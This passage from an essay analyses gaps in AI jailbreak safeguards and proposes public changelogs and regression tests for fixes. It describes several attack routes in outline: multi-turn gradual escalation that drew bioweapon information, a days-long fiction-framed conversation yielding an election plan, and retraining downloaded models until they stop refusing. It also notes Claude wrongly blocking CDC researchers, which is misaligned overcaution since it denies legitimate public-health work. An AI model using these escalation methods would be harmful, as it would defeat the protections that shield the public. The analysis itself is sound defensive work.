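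Using an old model limits some attackers more than others. Someone looking for unknown software flaws wants the most capable model available, but someone planning fake social media accounts doesn't need it. Retiring old models would close the gap but hurt customers who depend on them. A less disruptive option is to put new classifiers in front of old models, which is fairly easy if the classifiers read only text.

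Even an up-to-date classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were off for 11 months for contractors' exchanges with its models. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August risk report. Contractors are easier to identify than anonymous customers, so this traffic was probably less risky than the same amount from the public. But retraining the classifiers during that period would not have protected any of the 133 million exchanges.

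### Copies that nobody can update

Some developers publish a model's parameters, so anyone can download the model and run it. The developer can patch the version on its own website and publish a better one for download, but it can't change the copies people already have. Fire and colleagues point out that no company, update cycle or regulation can erase those copies either.

The safeguards around a hosted model don't come with the download either. The user decides whether to run a classifier, and no provider monitors the logs or can close the user's account. The user can also retrain the model until it stops refusing. Fire and colleagues describe "dark" models that are sold openly and advertised as having no ethical limits. An attacker can also use a downloaded model to write jailbreaks for a hosted one, so the gap also affects companies that never publish their models' parameters.

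Developers mostly have to act before release. Fire and colleagues recommend leaving material such as bomb-making instructions out of the training data, so that every copy of the model lacks it. However, a model may still work out dangerous steps from ordinary chemistry, and a user can supply the missing material. Fire and colleagues also hope that "machine unlearning", which makes a trained model lose particular knowledge, could remove dangerous abilities from models already released. That could work for a hosted model, but the owner of a downloaded model would have to choose to install the new version, and an attacker has no reason to do so.

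### Harms outside the priority areas

Providers concentrate their strongest safeguards on weapons and cyberattacks, where a single jailbreak could do the most damage. For most other subjects they rely more on safety training, which is easier to get past. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, found that one model took far less time to jailbreak on other subjects than on biology.

The election plan and the petrol bomb recipes in Kuszmar's work belong to this second group. Stokel-Walker's source had previously got Claude to write adult sexual content. None of these would qualify for Anthropic's or OpenAI's paid jailbreak programmes, which cover only biology.

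This order of priorities makes sense if a provider looks at one incident at a time, but less clearly so for small, frequent harms. Suppose a jailbreak helps with 10,000 frauds that cost their victims $2,000 each. No single fraud would alarm a government, but together they cost $20 million. A severity scale based on the worst thing an attacker could do with a jailbreak will tend to underrate such a case. Anthropic's draft scale covers only cyberattacks, so it doesn't apply to these frauds at all.

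Strict filters would also be hard to justify here, because a campaign worker, a journalist and a propagandist may all ask how to reach frustrated voters in Detroit, and the first two ask far more often. Providers therefore depend heavily on catching misuse afterwards. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a commercial influence operation that used Claude to write for around 70 fraudulent news outlets, with more than 250 fake accounts commenting on the articles. The operation had already published a good deal by then, and there is no way to tell from the operations found how many went unnoticed.

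### Long conversations

Gradual escalation can work even in biology, which is a priority area. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report on tests by the technology company Cisco. Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by steering the conversation a little at a time. Success rates reached 88%, and no model resisted completely.

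These results seem to conflict with the hours that the AI Security Institute's experts needed, probably because the two were measuring different things. The institute was looking for a universal jailbreak, which is much harder than getting some forbidden information. An 88% success rate therefore doesn't mean that 88% of would-be attackers would get a usable weapon design. The safeguards also made the opposite mistake when Claude blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak.

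*Transformer*'s conversation was far longer, at nearly 50,000 words over several days. It began with fiction unrelated to modern elections, and the model revised its ideas as the user questioned whether they would work. Michael Tchuindjang, who studies jailbreaks at UWE Bristol, told Stokel-Walker that "the conversation itself can become the attack surface".

A classifier that scores each message separately will miss an attack whose parts all look fairly innocent. Suppose it blocks anything above 0.8, and an attacker sends ten messages that each score 0.2. None comes close to the threshold. If the provider treats the scores as independent probabilities of harm, the chance that at least one message is harmful is

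1 − (1 − 0.2)^10 ≈ 0.89

and a filter using this combined score would block the conversation. But a harmless user who sends 100 messages scoring 0.02 each gets a combined score of 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87, so the filter would block that conversation too. Adding up suspicion punishes people for talking a lot.

A better classifier would assess where the whole conversation was heading. That takes more computing power, and Google DeepMind found with its probes that training on long prompts also takes a lot of computation. Anthropic's exchange classifier helps against coded answers, but an attack spread over several days may leave few clues in any one exchange.

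### Whom providers hear from

All these gaps are known because somebody reported them. People who profit from keeping a jailbreak secret are less likely to report it, so the reports a provider receives are a biased sample of the jailbreaks in use.

An invented example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose there are 100 working jailbreaks. Researchers and hobbyists hold 80 and report half of them, while criminals hold 20 and 5% of those reach the provider. The provider receives 41 reports, only one of them about a criminal's jailbreak. From these reports, it would estimate the criminals' share at about 2%, when the true figure is 20%. If it then patches all 41, criminals hold 19 of the remaining 59, or 32%. The real outcome should be somewhat better if criminals and hobbyists use similar techniques, since a patch for a reported jailbreak may also stop an unreported one that resembles it.

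The bias also makes trends in reports hard to interpret. If reports fall by half, there may be half as many jailbreaks, or people may be reporting half as large a share of those they find. A provider that has just strengthened its classifiers will tend to prefer the first explanation.

One way to estimate what is missing is to compare two separate searches, as ecologists do when they count animals by catching them twice. Suppose a company's red team finds 40 techniques and outsiders report 30, with 12 on both lists. The red team has found 12 of the outsiders' 30, or 40%. If its 40 techniques are also 40% of the total, there are

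40 × 30 / 12 = 100

techniques altogether. The two lists contain 58 between them, which leaves 42 that the company doesn't know about. The true number is probably higher, because easy jailbreaks tend to end up on both lists and the ones that criminals guard carefully end up on neither.

Usage logs are the main way to learn about jailbreaks by people who will never report them. After Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken Fable 5, Anthropic reviewed recent usage and, according to SecurityWeek, found no evidence that anyone had got past its safeguards to obtain something really dangerous. But if the tools that search the logs resemble the classifiers that protect the model, an attack that evades the classifiers may well evade the log search too. Malinor's report, if true, is a small sign that monitoring can miss misuse, because Anthropic never restricted the account involved even though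 the model repeatedly gave answers that broke Anthropic's policies. When people run downloaded models, the developer gets neither reports nor logs.

### What a public record would let outsiders check

Outsiders often can't tell which side of a jailbreak dispute is right. In its reply to Pliny, Anthropic claimed that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5. This is plausible, since blocked requests go to an older model, but readers couldn't confirm it. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* notes that neither the full demonstration nor the classifiers' response to it was public, and that the side with the stronger reputation tends to win such disputes.

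Software companies deal with this partly through changelogs, which list what changed in each version, and shared identifiers for each flaw. They also run regression tests, repeating old tests on each new version to check that old faults have not returned. Some of this already exists for jailbreaks.

| Record | What it would contain | What outsiders could check | What exists already |
|---|---|---|---|
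| Changelog | The date of each patch, the models it covers, and whether it changed the model, a classifier or the interface | Whether "resolved" meant a real change, and who received it | Anthropic announced its Fable 5 classifier with a block rate, and its release notes list some interface changes without giving reasons |
| Shared identifier | One label for a technique at every company | Which companies have fixed it | CERT/CC numbers its notes, and lists a status for each company it notified |
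| Regression tests | The success rate of old attacks on each new model | Whether a new model has lost an old fix | OpenAI published before-and-after rates for one prompt injection attack on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol |

The Inception note has an identifier, VU#667211, with a suffix for each of the two jailbreaks, so anyone can refer to them without repeating a prompt. But the note lists six of the seven companies as "unknown", so the identifier is of little use for learning about fixes. Jailbreaks are also harder to number than software flaws, because somebody has to decide when a variant is different enough to count as new.

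Even a short changelog entry could be useful. If Anthropic had published the date of its Inception fix and the models it applied to, Kuszmar's retest would have shown whether the fix had failed or had never reached the model he was using. The entry wouldn't need to include the prompt or explain how the classifier recognised it, so attackers would learn little.

Regression tests require many attempts, because a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. If a prompt still succeeds with probability *p*, the number of independent tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success is

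*n* = log 0.05 / log (1 − *p*)

If a jailbreak works 10% of the time, a tester needs 29 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. If it works 1% of the time, the tester needs 299. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a patch works. A single success is more informative. If a patch had cut Inception's success rate to 1%, someone who tried it five times would have only about a 5% chance of getting through, so a success within five tries suggests that the real rate is a good deal higher.

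A provider that knows the exact test prompts can train on them and pass without blocking their variants, and it can decline to publish a bad result. An independent body could keep the prompts private, add paraphrases for each new model and publish only the success rates. CERT/CC already reproduces some jailbreaks, as it did with Kuszmar's first report on ChatGPT. Repeating those tests whenever a company releases a model would be a modest extension of that work. With such tests in place, Anthropic could have learned whether Inception still worked without waiting for Kuszmar.
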